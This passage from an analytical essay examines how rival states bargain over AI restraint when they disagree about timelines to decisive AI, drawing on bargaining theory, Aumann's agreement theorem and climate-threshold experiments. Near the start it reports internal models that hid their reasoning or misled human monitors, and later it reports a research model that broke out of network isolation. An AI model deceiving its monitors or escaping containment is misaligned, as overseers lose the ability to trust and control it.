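A government may also not know the facts that its rivals think it is hiding. Washington can't report the abilities of a model that a company hasn't shown it, but Beijing might not believe that Washington hasn't seen the model. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. The companies may also be mistaken about their own models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Axios's sources described internal models that concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. If so, a company could share all its test results in good faith and still mislead the recipient.

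### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

The state leading in AI gains in negotiation if its rival thinks decisive AI is close. Suppose state A leads, and its government privately sees a 10 percent chance of decisive AI within the term. If B shares that estimate, and ignoring the costs of racing, the most A can get in a deal is 0.52. If A persuades B that the chance is 80 percent, B will accept a deal that gives A 0.66. Exaggeration can also lead a rival to waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes states revealing part of a new capability so that competitors spend on countermeasures to something they only partly understand.

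The same claim could provoke an attack. Patell and Guest warn that if other states see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may take extreme preventive action, and some might accept a risk of nuclear war. Whether a decisive advantage was technically possible would make no difference to them. A state close to AGI also has to consider theft and sabotage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises American officials to rehearse when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. Officials in Beijing who read that would have good reason to keep quiet about a breakthrough.

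*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains why bargaining and reassurance give states opposite incentives to misrepresent themselves. A state that is bargaining wants to look more determined than it is, while one trying to calm a rival wants to look less hostile than it is. Talks on restraint would involve both. If the United States claimed that decisive AI was two years away, it would support a demand for compensation but also reveal to China how long it had to act.

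A state that is behind in AI has reason to claim indifference. In the example, if B shares A's estimate but convinces A that it is sceptical, B can keep up to 0.14 more of the stakes. But the bluff risks preventing a deal. If each side would lose only 0.05 of the stakes by racing and A believes B's claim, A will conclude that no deal is possible and walk away, even though both would have accepted any deal that gave A a share between 0.61 and 0.71.

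After the American Moon landing in July 1969, the Soviet Union denied ever having been in the race, and it admitted the truth only in 1989, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Soviet Race to the Moon*. Its lunar-landing programme had in fact continued into the early 1970s, as Little recounts in an article for the History channel. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* quotes the Soviet journalist Yaroslav Golovanov, who said that secrecy first served to stop anyone from overtaking the country and later to hide that someone had. Embarrassment was therefore a large part of the motive. The denial didn't fool American intelligence. A Soviet Moon rocket exploded on its launch pad on 3 July 1969, the president's daily intelligence brief reported a failed launch two days later, and a spy satellite photographed the damage that August. Satellites could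 not detect a failed AI training run this way, because it leaves no visible damage.

China's public position is open to the same doubt. Rendall and colleagues write that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". The United States would struggle to tell whether China had no interest in racing or was hiding its efforts well.

Governments can also exaggerate the danger of AI. If B persuades A that a race would do each side an extra 0.1 of damage, A's no-deal value falls by 0.1, so A will settle for less. The side that is ahead can also gain from alarm, because a common limit adopted today preserves its lead. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in an essay calling for common limits across the industry, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, endorsed the idea. Both may be sincere, but a competitor could reasonably ask whether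 OpenAI would have proposed the limits if it had been in third place.

Suspicion of this kind can also lead states to discount honest warnings. In July 1914, Russia sincerely warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Fearon concludes that the warnings barely changed German beliefs.

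### What would make a timeline believable

A government can easily misstate its timeline, so one that wants to be believed has to back its statements with costly actions. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types of costly signal described in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* to AI. A government can accept a cost up front, commit itself to later costs, stake its reputation on a public promise, or make an investment that it recovers only if it behaves in a certain way. Yoder adds that the signal only needs to be costly for a government that is pretending. An action is therefore evidence of a government's timeline only if a government with a different timeline would not have done the same thing.

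Heavy spending on data centres is weak evidence that a government expects decisive AI soon, because a government that expects AI to be a profitable ordinary industry would also spend heavily. Much of the money may also come from private investors, whose expectations aren't the government's. Building data centres to signal this belief may also bring decisive AI closer, much as mobilising troops, Fearon's standard example of a costly signal, shows resolve but also prepares for war.

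Export controls on chips are better evidence of a government's timeline, because a government with a long timeline would be reluctant to lose the sales. But a government may also impose them for other reasons, such as to weaken a rival's economy or armed forces. A CNAS report recommends keeping American technology from aiding China's AI development. It assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is coming, without judging whether or when it will. An official who thought AGI unlikely could adopt the same policy as insurance.

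Even a unilateral pause, which would seem to be the clearest signal of a government's beliefs about AI, could be hard for rivals to interpret. OpenAI provided a small example when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Observers abroad could conclude that OpenAI feared what it was building, had a security fault to repair, or had models good enough to escape. The pause was also short compared with a lead that Scher and colleagues put at about six months. A longer pause by a whole country would sacrifice more, but a government that expected little from AI would sacrifice the least, so rivals might take the pause as evidence of a long timeline.

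Rival states might also take a government's reassurances for a trick. Patell and Guest argue that a state planning to use a decisive AI advantage against its rivals has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful state, so it would make any up-front sacrifice that a peaceful state would make. They see more promise in deposits that a government forfeits if it breaks its word, but a large enough advantage could make even those worth losing.

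Inspections let a rival see the evidence for itself. However, the inspected government could still keep its best work at an undeclared site, and a state that is behind may request inspections to learn the leader's methods. Agreeing to inspections is also an ambiguous sign of what a government believes. It might open its data centres because it fears decisive AI, or because it doesn't think they contain anything decisive.

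A combination of these acts would be harder to explain away. If a government gave up chip sales, paused its own companies for a year and let foreign inspectors count its chips, few motives other than fear of an early and dangerous system would explain all three. But before talks began, it would already have given up much of what it could have traded for a rival's restraint.

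## Open disagreement between states that share the same evidence

Suppose A overcomes all these obstacles. Its companies let B's experts examine their unreleased models, the experts trust what they find, and each government knows everything the other knows. A's leaders might still see an 80 percent chance of decisive AI within the term, and B's leaders 10 percent. Theorists have argued since the 1960s about whether two rational parties with the same evidence could disagree like this. If they could, disclosure would not always bring the two governments to the same estimate.

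### The common prior assumption

A prior is the probability that someone assigns before seeing the evidence. In 1968 the economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people assign different probabilities only because they have different information. On his view, two people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for disagreeing, so they must have started from the same prior, which is known as the common prior assumption.

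Fearon relies on Harsanyi's argument when he asks why two states might disagree about who would win a war. Emotion can bias their leaders, who may come to believe their own rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. The world is complex, so analysts in two countries can draw different conclusions from the same facts about weapons and tactics. Each state may also have private information, which Fearon counts as the only fully rational source of disagreement. He finds the explanation from complexity "entirely plausible" but classes it as bounded rationality, meaning that people have a limited ability to reason through hard problems. If A's and B's analysts read the same test results and reached estimates of 80 percent and 10 percent, he would conclude that at least one side had reasoned imperfectly, though he couldn't tell which from the disagreement alone.

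### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann drew a stronger conclusion from the same assumption. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), he proved that if two people have the same prior and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if they rest on different information. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

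To see why, suppose that A and B share a prior and that their estimates of 80 and 10 percent are common knowledge.

1. List every situation that could be the true one as far as A can tell. Add those that B would think possible in any of these situations, then those that A would think possible in any of the new ones, and continue until the list stops growing.
2. In every situation on the list, A's information leads it to 80 percent. If one of them led A to a different figure, then somewhere in the chain of "A knows that B knows" there would be a doubt about A's estimate, and it would not be common knowledge.
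3. A's estimate averaged over the whole list is therefore 80 percent.
4. By the same reasoning, B's average over the list is 10 percent.
5. Both averages measure the same thing, which is the probability that the shared prior gives to decisive AI across the list. It can't be both 80 and 10 percent.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose bias nobody knows. Two people start out thinking every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

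If each person may toss the coin several times, and neither knows how many tosses the other made, agreement takes longer. An estimate of 2/3 could also come from three heads in four tosses, so the figure alone doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, and each person may trust their own tosses more. Aumann's result implies that they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging and revising their estimates. B's leaders face the same difficulty when A tells them "80 percent", because they can't tell whether the figure is based on years of secret measurements or one enthusiastic briefing.

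The conditions are hard for states to meet. The two people in the example trust each other's reports, and governments have good reasons not to. Knowing each other's estimates also isn't enough. Aumann describes a case in which one person says 1/2, the other says 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They don't converge because the second can't be sure that the first knows the 1/3. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies assumptions that the proof uses but the theorem doesn't state. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each revises it by the standard rule of probability.

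Aumann did not treat the common prior assumption as settled. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily" about probabilities, which might count against the assumption. But he thought this evidence was inconclusive, because each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias. He added that trying to reconcile two estimates makes sense if the parties are in effect exchanging information, but not if their priors differ.

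### Whether a rival's confidence should change one's mind

Political scientists have argued over what Aumann's result means for mutual optimism, the case Fearon describes, in which both sides expect to do well from a war. If two rational states know that both are willing to fight, each learns something about the other's private information.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), explain this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play, since it beats half the numbers Bob could have. But Bob would reason the same way and play only with a 4 or more, so her 4 could tie at best. She needs a 5. Bob also works this out, so a 5 is no longer good enough either. That leaves only a 6, but if both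 play only with a 6, they tie and lose the fee, so neither ever agrees to play.

A state may have good private news about its troops or allies that makes it optimistic about a war. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism never leads two states with a common prior to war if war requires both to choose it and either can opt for a settlement. Each should infer from the other's willingness to fight that it has overrated itself or underrated its opponent. The result holds even if leaders ignore some unwelcome news, but it can fail if a leader rules out the true situation altogether.

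Slantchev and Tarar think the proof's peaceful outcome comes from its assumptions. In an example from their *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), war is worth 1/4 of the prize to each side, and the available settlement gives one side 1/5. That side would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules its opponent can impose the settlement just by choosing to negotiate. Slantchev and Tarar also argue that the dice game resembles a trade more than a crisis. Someone who offers to trade a risky asset reveals that they expect to gain, because a person with bad private news has no reason to offer. In a crisis, a weak state may threaten war to get better terms, so a threat is much weaker evidence of strength.

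In Slantchev and Tarar's model, one state makes an offer without knowing how strong its opponent is, and war occurs only when both are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, reply that this is nearly true by definition, because Slantchev and Tarar call the first state optimistic exactly when it is confident enough to make an offer that risks war. They also show that the result no longer holds if the first state has even a little private information. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, still describes the role of mutual optimism as long debated.

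Slantchev and Tarar's objection to imposed settlements is persuasive for AI, because no government can impose restraint on a rival that prefers to build, and either can start racing alone. Fey and Ramsay's argument still partly holds, since B should wonder what A knows if A turns down a generous freeze. But A may be holding out for better terms, so B can't conclude much from the refusal. And if B already has all of A's evidence, the refusal gives it no new information about AI, and B would think that A had misjudged the evidence.

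### Bargaining without a common prior

The disagreement between A and B can last if they started from different priors. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that the common prior plays "a critical role" in their 2007 result. They show that the result holds for some differences between priors, but other differences may lead to war. They also show that a model in which people share a prior but reason imperfectly can be rewritten as one in which they reason perfectly from different priors, and vice versa, without changing anyone's best choice. They prefer the version with imperfect reasoning because it explains where the disagreement comes from, but call the choice largely a matter of taste. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped the common prior in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004) and found that war was one possible result.

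The economist Muhamet Yildiz studied how different priors affect the timing of a deal. In *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003), two players divide a sum of money, and each is optimistic about its own bargaining power, measured by its chance of making the offers. They agree at once if both expect the optimism to last long enough. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), the players learn as they bargain, and agreement can be delayed. Each expects the other to learn from events that it was too optimistic, so both wait. If they are patient enough, the delay can be very long.

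His players disagree about who will have the upper hand in the talks, while A and B disagree about what happens if the talks fail. His immediate-agreement result therefore doesn't apply to the two-state example, where a large enough gap in timelines leaves no terms both states would accept, however long the beliefs last. His explanation of delay still applies.

### Waiting for events to convince the other side

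With racing costs of 0.1 for each side, the example left room for a deal that gave A between 0.56 and 0.62, assuming the two would otherwise race for the whole term. Suppose instead that evidence will arrive partway through and settle, for both governments, whether decisive AI is coming within the term. If it is, they will agree to give A 0.7 of the stakes and B 0.3. If not, they will split the stakes equally. Each side bears racing costs only until the evidence arrives.

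Each government now expects the evidence to prove it right. A expects an average share of 0.66 after waiting and B expects 0.48, minus what each loses by racing before then. If the evidence arrives a quarter of the way through the term, waiting is worth 0.635 to A and 0.455 to B. The total of 1.09 is more than the whole, so no split today satisfies both. One did when neither expected to learn anything. By this arithmetic, they would sign at once only if the evidence were due more than 70 percent of the way through the term.

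A considers waiting for the evidence more dangerous than B does. Suppose that decisive AI, if it comes within the term, is equally likely to arrive at any point in it, and that its arrival during a race lowers each side's payoff by 0.3 on average. A puts the chance that it arrives in the first quarter of the term, before the evidence does, at 20 percent, and B puts it at 2.5 percent. This risk lowers the value of waiting by 0.06 for A and 0.0075 for B, an eightfold difference that matches the ratio between their estimates.

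| When the evidence arrives | Shared loss | A accepts a deal today above | B accepts a deal today that leaves A below | Deal today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not before the term ends | None | 0.56 | 0.62 | Yes |
| After a quarter of the term | None | 0.635 | 0.545 | No |
| After a quarter of the term | 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.5525 | No |
| After half of the term | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.585 | Yes |

Nearly all the concessions in the table's last two rows come from A. B's leaders see little harm in waiting and can benefit from A's impatience. If A's leaders expected to win a safe race, the shared loss would disappear and waiting would harm both sides equally. The side with the shorter timeline is in a hurry only if it also fears what might arrive.

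The example also assumes that the evidence gives enough warning. The event most likely to convince a sceptical government might be a system that is already close to decisive, and by then there may be little left to restrain. A's leaders could reasonably fear that B will accept their forecast only when it is too late for an agreement to help. B's leaders would object that this reasoning asks them never to question A's forecast.

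### Why AI forecasts may rest on different priors

People with different priors about a coin will usually converge if they watch enough tosses together. States can't resolve their disagreement about decisive AI this way, because it has never arrived and, if it does, will probably arrive only once. The available evidence consists of test scores, revenue, and measurements of the pace of research. How much these reveal about the future balance of power depends on beliefs that the evidence does little to change. A government that compares AI with electricity will expect decades of gradual spread, while one that compares it with nuclear weapons will expect a sudden shift, and test scores can't show which comparison is right.

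Forecasters who work together also disagree. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart, although they published their forecasts together and presumably shared most of their evidence. This doesn't prove that their priors differed, since one may have reasoned better than the other. Information also affects forecasts, and Lifland revised his after METR's report.

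The best reply is that priors come from experience. B's leaders may be sceptical because they have watched several supposed revolutions spread slowly, and A's may be alarmed because they have spent years talking to people who build AI. Both kinds of experience are information, so on Harsanyi's view the two governments have different evidence and could learn from each other. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Each government should therefore treat the other's estimate, 80 percent for A and 10 percent for B, as evidence.

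Different priors can also explain too much, because any failed negotiation could be attributed to them. Debs raises a related objection to a model by Todd Sechser, in which a weaker state thinks future confrontations are more likely than its stronger rival does. He finds it unclear why the weaker state should believe this. Anyone who attributes B's scepticism to its prior should likewise be able to explain where that prior came from.

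This reply gives leaders good reason to be less sure of themselves, but it is less useful to negotiators, because a government can't convey decades of experience in a briefing, and a rival might not trust the account if it could. Fey and Ramsay's equivalence result also suggests that B's behaviour won't reveal whether its leaders have an unusual prior or reason imperfectly from a common one.

### What disclosure can and can't fix

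If B's 10 percent reflects ignorance of what A's unreleased models can do, an inspection could raise it a great deal. But if B's leaders doubt that any model could upset the balance of power, their experts could examine every model A has and barely change their estimate. A would then have revealed some of its secrets without getting a deal. Before offering an inspection, A's officials can get some idea of which explanation is right by asking which results would change B's mind and whether B accepts the published ones. If B accepts them and still says 10 percent, more results of the same kind probably won't help.

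A government that assumes common priors could mistake honest disagreement for bluffing. After showing B all its evidence, A's leaders might decide that a rational government could no longer honestly believe 10 percent, and that B must be bluffing to get better terms. They would then demand as much as a bluffing B would concede, and if B was honest, the talks would fail.

Disclosure can remove a disagreement that comes from private information. If the two governments disagree because their priors differ, they need terms that both can accept while still disagreeing, such as payments that depend on whose forecast turns out to be right.

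## Disagreement over whether any decisive threshold exists

If payments depend on whose forecast turns out to be right, both sides must be able to recognise the forecast event when it happens. State A's leaders expect such an event, the arrival of decisive AI. Some governments and scholars doubt that it will ever happen, so a better forecast of its date is of little use to them.

A dispute about dates is easier to settle than one about whether a decisive threshold exists. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Miles Brundage expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, so one of these forecasts will look wrong fairly soon.

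The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, have a different kind of disagreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they recall the *AI 2027* team asking them what the world will look like in 2027. They answered that it will look much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045, or whichever year the world will be transformed, and Narayanan and Kapoor had no such year to offer.

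### The argument for a threshold

The main argument for a decisive threshold is that once AI can do AI research well, each generation of systems helps build the next, and progress speeds up. Suppose A's companies reach that point four months before B's, and research then runs ten times as fast (a figure invented for illustration). In those four months, A's companies make as much progress as they would have made in 40 months at the earlier pace. The gap could keep growing if A uses its better systems to earn more money and buy more computing power.

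RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for the point at which an early lead in AGI becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. Zweibelson goes further in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026). He expects AI to exceed human ability within a decade or less and to bring "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought and war.

For A's lead to be decisive, B must also be unable to copy A's systems, and better AI must bring A more power. Graylin disputes both conditions in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. On the first, he points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened its export controls. On the second, he says armed forces need certified models that fit their procedures.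 Citing press reports, he says American planners used a 20-month-old model for recent operations against Iran because certification couldn't keep up with new releases.

The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because if AI sped up research tenfold, even a two-month lead would contain 20 months of research at the earlier pace. Graylin and CNAS make the stronger argument that to turn AGI into power, a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

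Fearon doubts that AGI would free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation because of similar practical obstacles. Nobody could realistically test a first strike meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. But Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so belief in a threshold can matter even if none exists.

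### The argument for gradual change

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that AI may transform society, as electricity did. They expect this to happen slowly because companies must first build products around a new ability, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are plain. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

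The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the related argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that competition between great powers depends on how widely a technology spreads through their economies. Narayanan and Kapoor follow him on this, according to the essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. If Ding is right, A could build the best model in the world and still lose ground to a rival whose factories and hospitals make better use of an ordinary one. Beijing's emphasis on diffusion fits this view.

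Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned AI that improves itself. They replied that such a system would still face external obstacles, which no improvement in its design could remove. They also thought that researchers were nowhere close to building one.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism, because early adoption could be slow whether or not AI is continuous with them.

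The results of 2026 make "nowhere close" hard to defend. In August, the leading models were beginning to automate research, although humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). OpenAI said its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is further evidence against "nowhere close".

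This supports the claim that AI can speed up AI research, but it is much weaker evidence that a lead would last or bring lasting power. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance quickly. For the same reason, they told readers not to adopt their view just because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them.

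Narayanan and Kapoor's position is consistent, but it is awkward for a negotiator because test results can't persuade a government that holds it. Such a government ought to change its mind if AI spread through the economy much faster than earlier technologies did, though that evidence might come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. They are developing a project to detect when AI agents gain abilities that could transform particular fields, although they don't think such abilities always lead to large effects.

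### Bargaining with a state that sees no threshold

Chatham House finds that states "disagree radically" about how important AI will be, and that this affects how willing they are to make trade-offs. CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026), written after a summit in New Delhi, describes the main near-term danger for countries like India as a few rich nations capturing the benefits of AI. A treaty that slowed AI down would not reduce that danger and might increase it.

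In the two-state example, when the shared loss was large and inspections were costly, B's 10 percent estimate left just enough room for a deal in which A compensated B. Suppose B's leaders now deny that any threshold exists. They expect 0.50 from a race and 0.44 from a freeze with inspections, so they need at least 0.06 in compensation. A gains only 0.02 from the freeze after its own inspection costs, so the change in B's estimate from 10 percent to zero is enough to prevent the deal.

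If A's leaders are the sceptics, a deal becomes easier, as it did when the laggard had the shorter timeline.

Disbelief in a decisive threshold need not prevent agreement on its own. A government that thinks perpetual-motion machines are impossible loses nothing by signing a treaty against them, but it would refuse if the treaty also restricted ordinary engines and let foreign inspectors into its engine factories. Similarly, B's leaders could happily give up decisive AI if the treaty covered nothing else. They object because a real limit would also cover products they want.

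### Naming what the treaty forbids

A narrow ban would need a definition of decisive AI, and governments don't agree on what AI is. Foreign Policy's *Governments Can’t Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) gives this as a core reason international action has been so weak. Some people use the term for chatbots, some for superintelligence and others for commonplace machine learning. The article treats disagreement about how fast and how far AI will change society as more important. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a modest effect on the economy over decades, whereas Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to transform nearly every sector within a very short time. The article acknowledges that clashing interests are also an obstacle, and it doesn't measure how much of the failure each cause explains.

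A CNAS report divides the American–Chinese competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it. Each phase presents governments with different choices and risks. CNAS warns, however, that the phases may blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". A treaty that forbade either state to enter the third phase would then be hard to enforce, because one state could say it was still only close to AGI and the other couldn't show otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor think people may be unable to tell whether AGI exists even after somebody has built it.

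Negotiators can avoid defining a decisive threshold by limiting something that inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues propose such a limit, a cap on computing power, but it also covers models that nobody considers decisive, which is the flaw B's leaders object to. A narrower rule would need a measurable trigger that both sides accept.

### Laboratory games with a hidden threshold

Laboratory games suggest that it matters a great deal whether negotiators know where a threshold lies. Economists designed the games with climate change in mind, to study what happens when a group must act together to avoid a catastrophe. They build on Scott Barrett's theory that if countries know where the danger begins, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, the threat of catastrophe is enough to enforce their agreement, because any country that did less than its share would bring the catastrophe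 on itself.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented emissions cuts. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions, then privately chose how many chips to buy.

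When the students knew that the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. The other two failed because one player in each gave far less than he or she had pledged. Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten avoided catastrophe.

In the other 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel picked it after everyone had contributed. Catastrophe was certain for 16 of these groups and at least 80 percent likely for the other four. Groups that were uncertain only about the threshold pledged about 158 chips on average but contributed 77.

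The prices of the chips explain the result. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so it is worth buying only if it reduces the buyer's expected loss by more than €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. If the range is only 10 chips wide, the same chip is worth €1.50. The formula for the widest range at which cooperation can hold is

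φ = X / (c<sub>B</sub> − b),

where X is the loss from catastrophe, c<sub>B</sub> is the price of an expensive chip and b is what each chip returns to its buyer. Here φ is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges on both sides of 15.8:

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
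|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 ended cooperation.

*Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014) is the closest of the three papers to the dispute between A and B, because it includes groups that faced no threshold. Those groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the threshold was uncertain and 151 when it was known. Fear of an uncertain threshold therefore led groups to buy more chips, but not enough to prevent catastrophe. The figures shared by the three papers match so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, so the papers shouldn't count as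 independent confirmations.

All these players knew whether a threshold existed, so no group was split between believers and deniers, as A and B are. The payoffs suggest that a sceptic would refuse to contribute even if everyone knew where the threshold would be. Suppose the threshold, if it is real, is exactly 150 chips, and nine players have bought 15 each. The tenth can complete the total for €6, of which €0.75 comes back. This is worth doing only if the player thinks there is more than a 35 percent chance that the threshold is real. The expected loss from refusing is €12 with A's 80 percent estimate but only €1.50 with B's 10 percent, so B would refuse.

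### From ten students to two rival states

The formula for φ has no term for the number of players, so having only two parties wouldn't by itself make an uncertain threshold safe. But states deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the other has done. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Uncertainty did less damage than in the single-round games. Groups contributed $101 on average when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, and $119 when they knew it was $120. Still, only 30 percent of the groups with an uncertain threshold reached $120, compared with 90 percent of the groups that knew the threshold.

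Some groups received a warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to $108 to $132, 70 percent of groups reached $120, but with ten groups in each condition, the improvement over no warning wasn't statistically significant. A warning with a wider range, $84 to $156, raised the share only to 40 percent. This suggests that a shared warning would have to be quite precise to change much for A and B.

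In the games, one player's extra chips can make up for another's shortfall. Restraint on AI doesn't add up this way, because if one state builds a dangerous system, another can't cancel the danger by building less. So a single defector or sceptic does more harm than in the games.

Crossing the threshold also hurts every player equally in these games, and nobody gains by crossing it first, so the games resemble a race to AI only in the loss that both sides would share. If decisive AI also gives its first owner an advantage, knowing where the threshold lies could encourage racing. The model by Roussel and colleagues, in which moderate uncertainty favoured a pause, supports this. More precise knowledge of the threshold should help A and B cooperate if both see it mainly as a danger, but could make cooperation harder if either sees it mainly as a prize.

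Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that scientists can reduce uncertainty about climate thresholds enough for fear of crossing them to sustain an agreement on its own. They recommend penalties that don't depend on that fear, such as the trade restrictions that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, placed on countries outside it. Brundage's idea of making access to advanced chips depend on compliance could serve the same purpose in an AI agreement. B's leaders could then have a reason to comply even if they didn't believe in the threshold, provided they needed A's chips more than the products they would give up.

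## Whether a state can hold one belief about AI timelines

The two-state example gives each government a single probability of decisive AI. Fearon's model and its successors make the same simplification. In real governments, ministries, agencies and advisers may disagree, and a decision on chip sales may rest on a different estimate from a treaty position.

### The unitary actor

Political scientists call this simplification the unitary-actor assumption, which treats a state as one person with one set of aims and beliefs. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) explained that the assumption gives the nation one set of goals, one set of options and "a single estimate of the consequences" of each option. A timeline attributed to "Washington" or "Beijing" is an estimate of this kind.

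Allison describes two alternatives. In the first, what looks like a national choice is the output of large organisations following their usual routines. An export office, for example, might keep licensing chips under its existing rules, whatever anybody in the capital thinks about superintelligence. In the second, policy results from bargaining among officials who have different aims and share power. Allison compares foreign policy to a chess game that an observer watches on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The observer assumes there is one player. But if the black rook keeps making moves that lose black a knight and leave the rook guarding the king, the observer may start to suspect that several people are playing black, and that one of them cares mainly about the rook.

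The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that leaders tend to see a rival state as more centralised and coordinated than it is, so they look for a plan behind uncoordinated actions.

### Three agencies and one figure

Suppose that A's 80 percent is the view of its export-control office alone. A's intelligence service puts the figure at 40 percent, and its foreign ministry, which runs the treaty talks, puts it at 5 percent. The table shows several ways to combine these into one figure for A and, for each, the smallest share of the stakes A would accept in a deal if its loss from racing is still 0.1.

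| Whose figure, or how A combines them | Chance of decisive AI within the term | Smallest share A accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control office | 80% | 0.56 |
| Average | 42% | 0.48 |
| Median | 40% | 0.48 |
| Average of the odds | 34% | 0.47 |
| Foreign ministry | 5% | 0.41 |

The fourth row comes from converting the three probabilities to odds (4, 0.67 and 0.05), multiplying them and taking the cube root. The result is odds of 0.52, or a probability of 34 percent. Statisticians call this geometric pooling, and call the ordinary average linear pooling. The average and the median happen to be close here. If the intelligence service had estimated 10 percent, the median would drop to 10 percent and the average only to 32.

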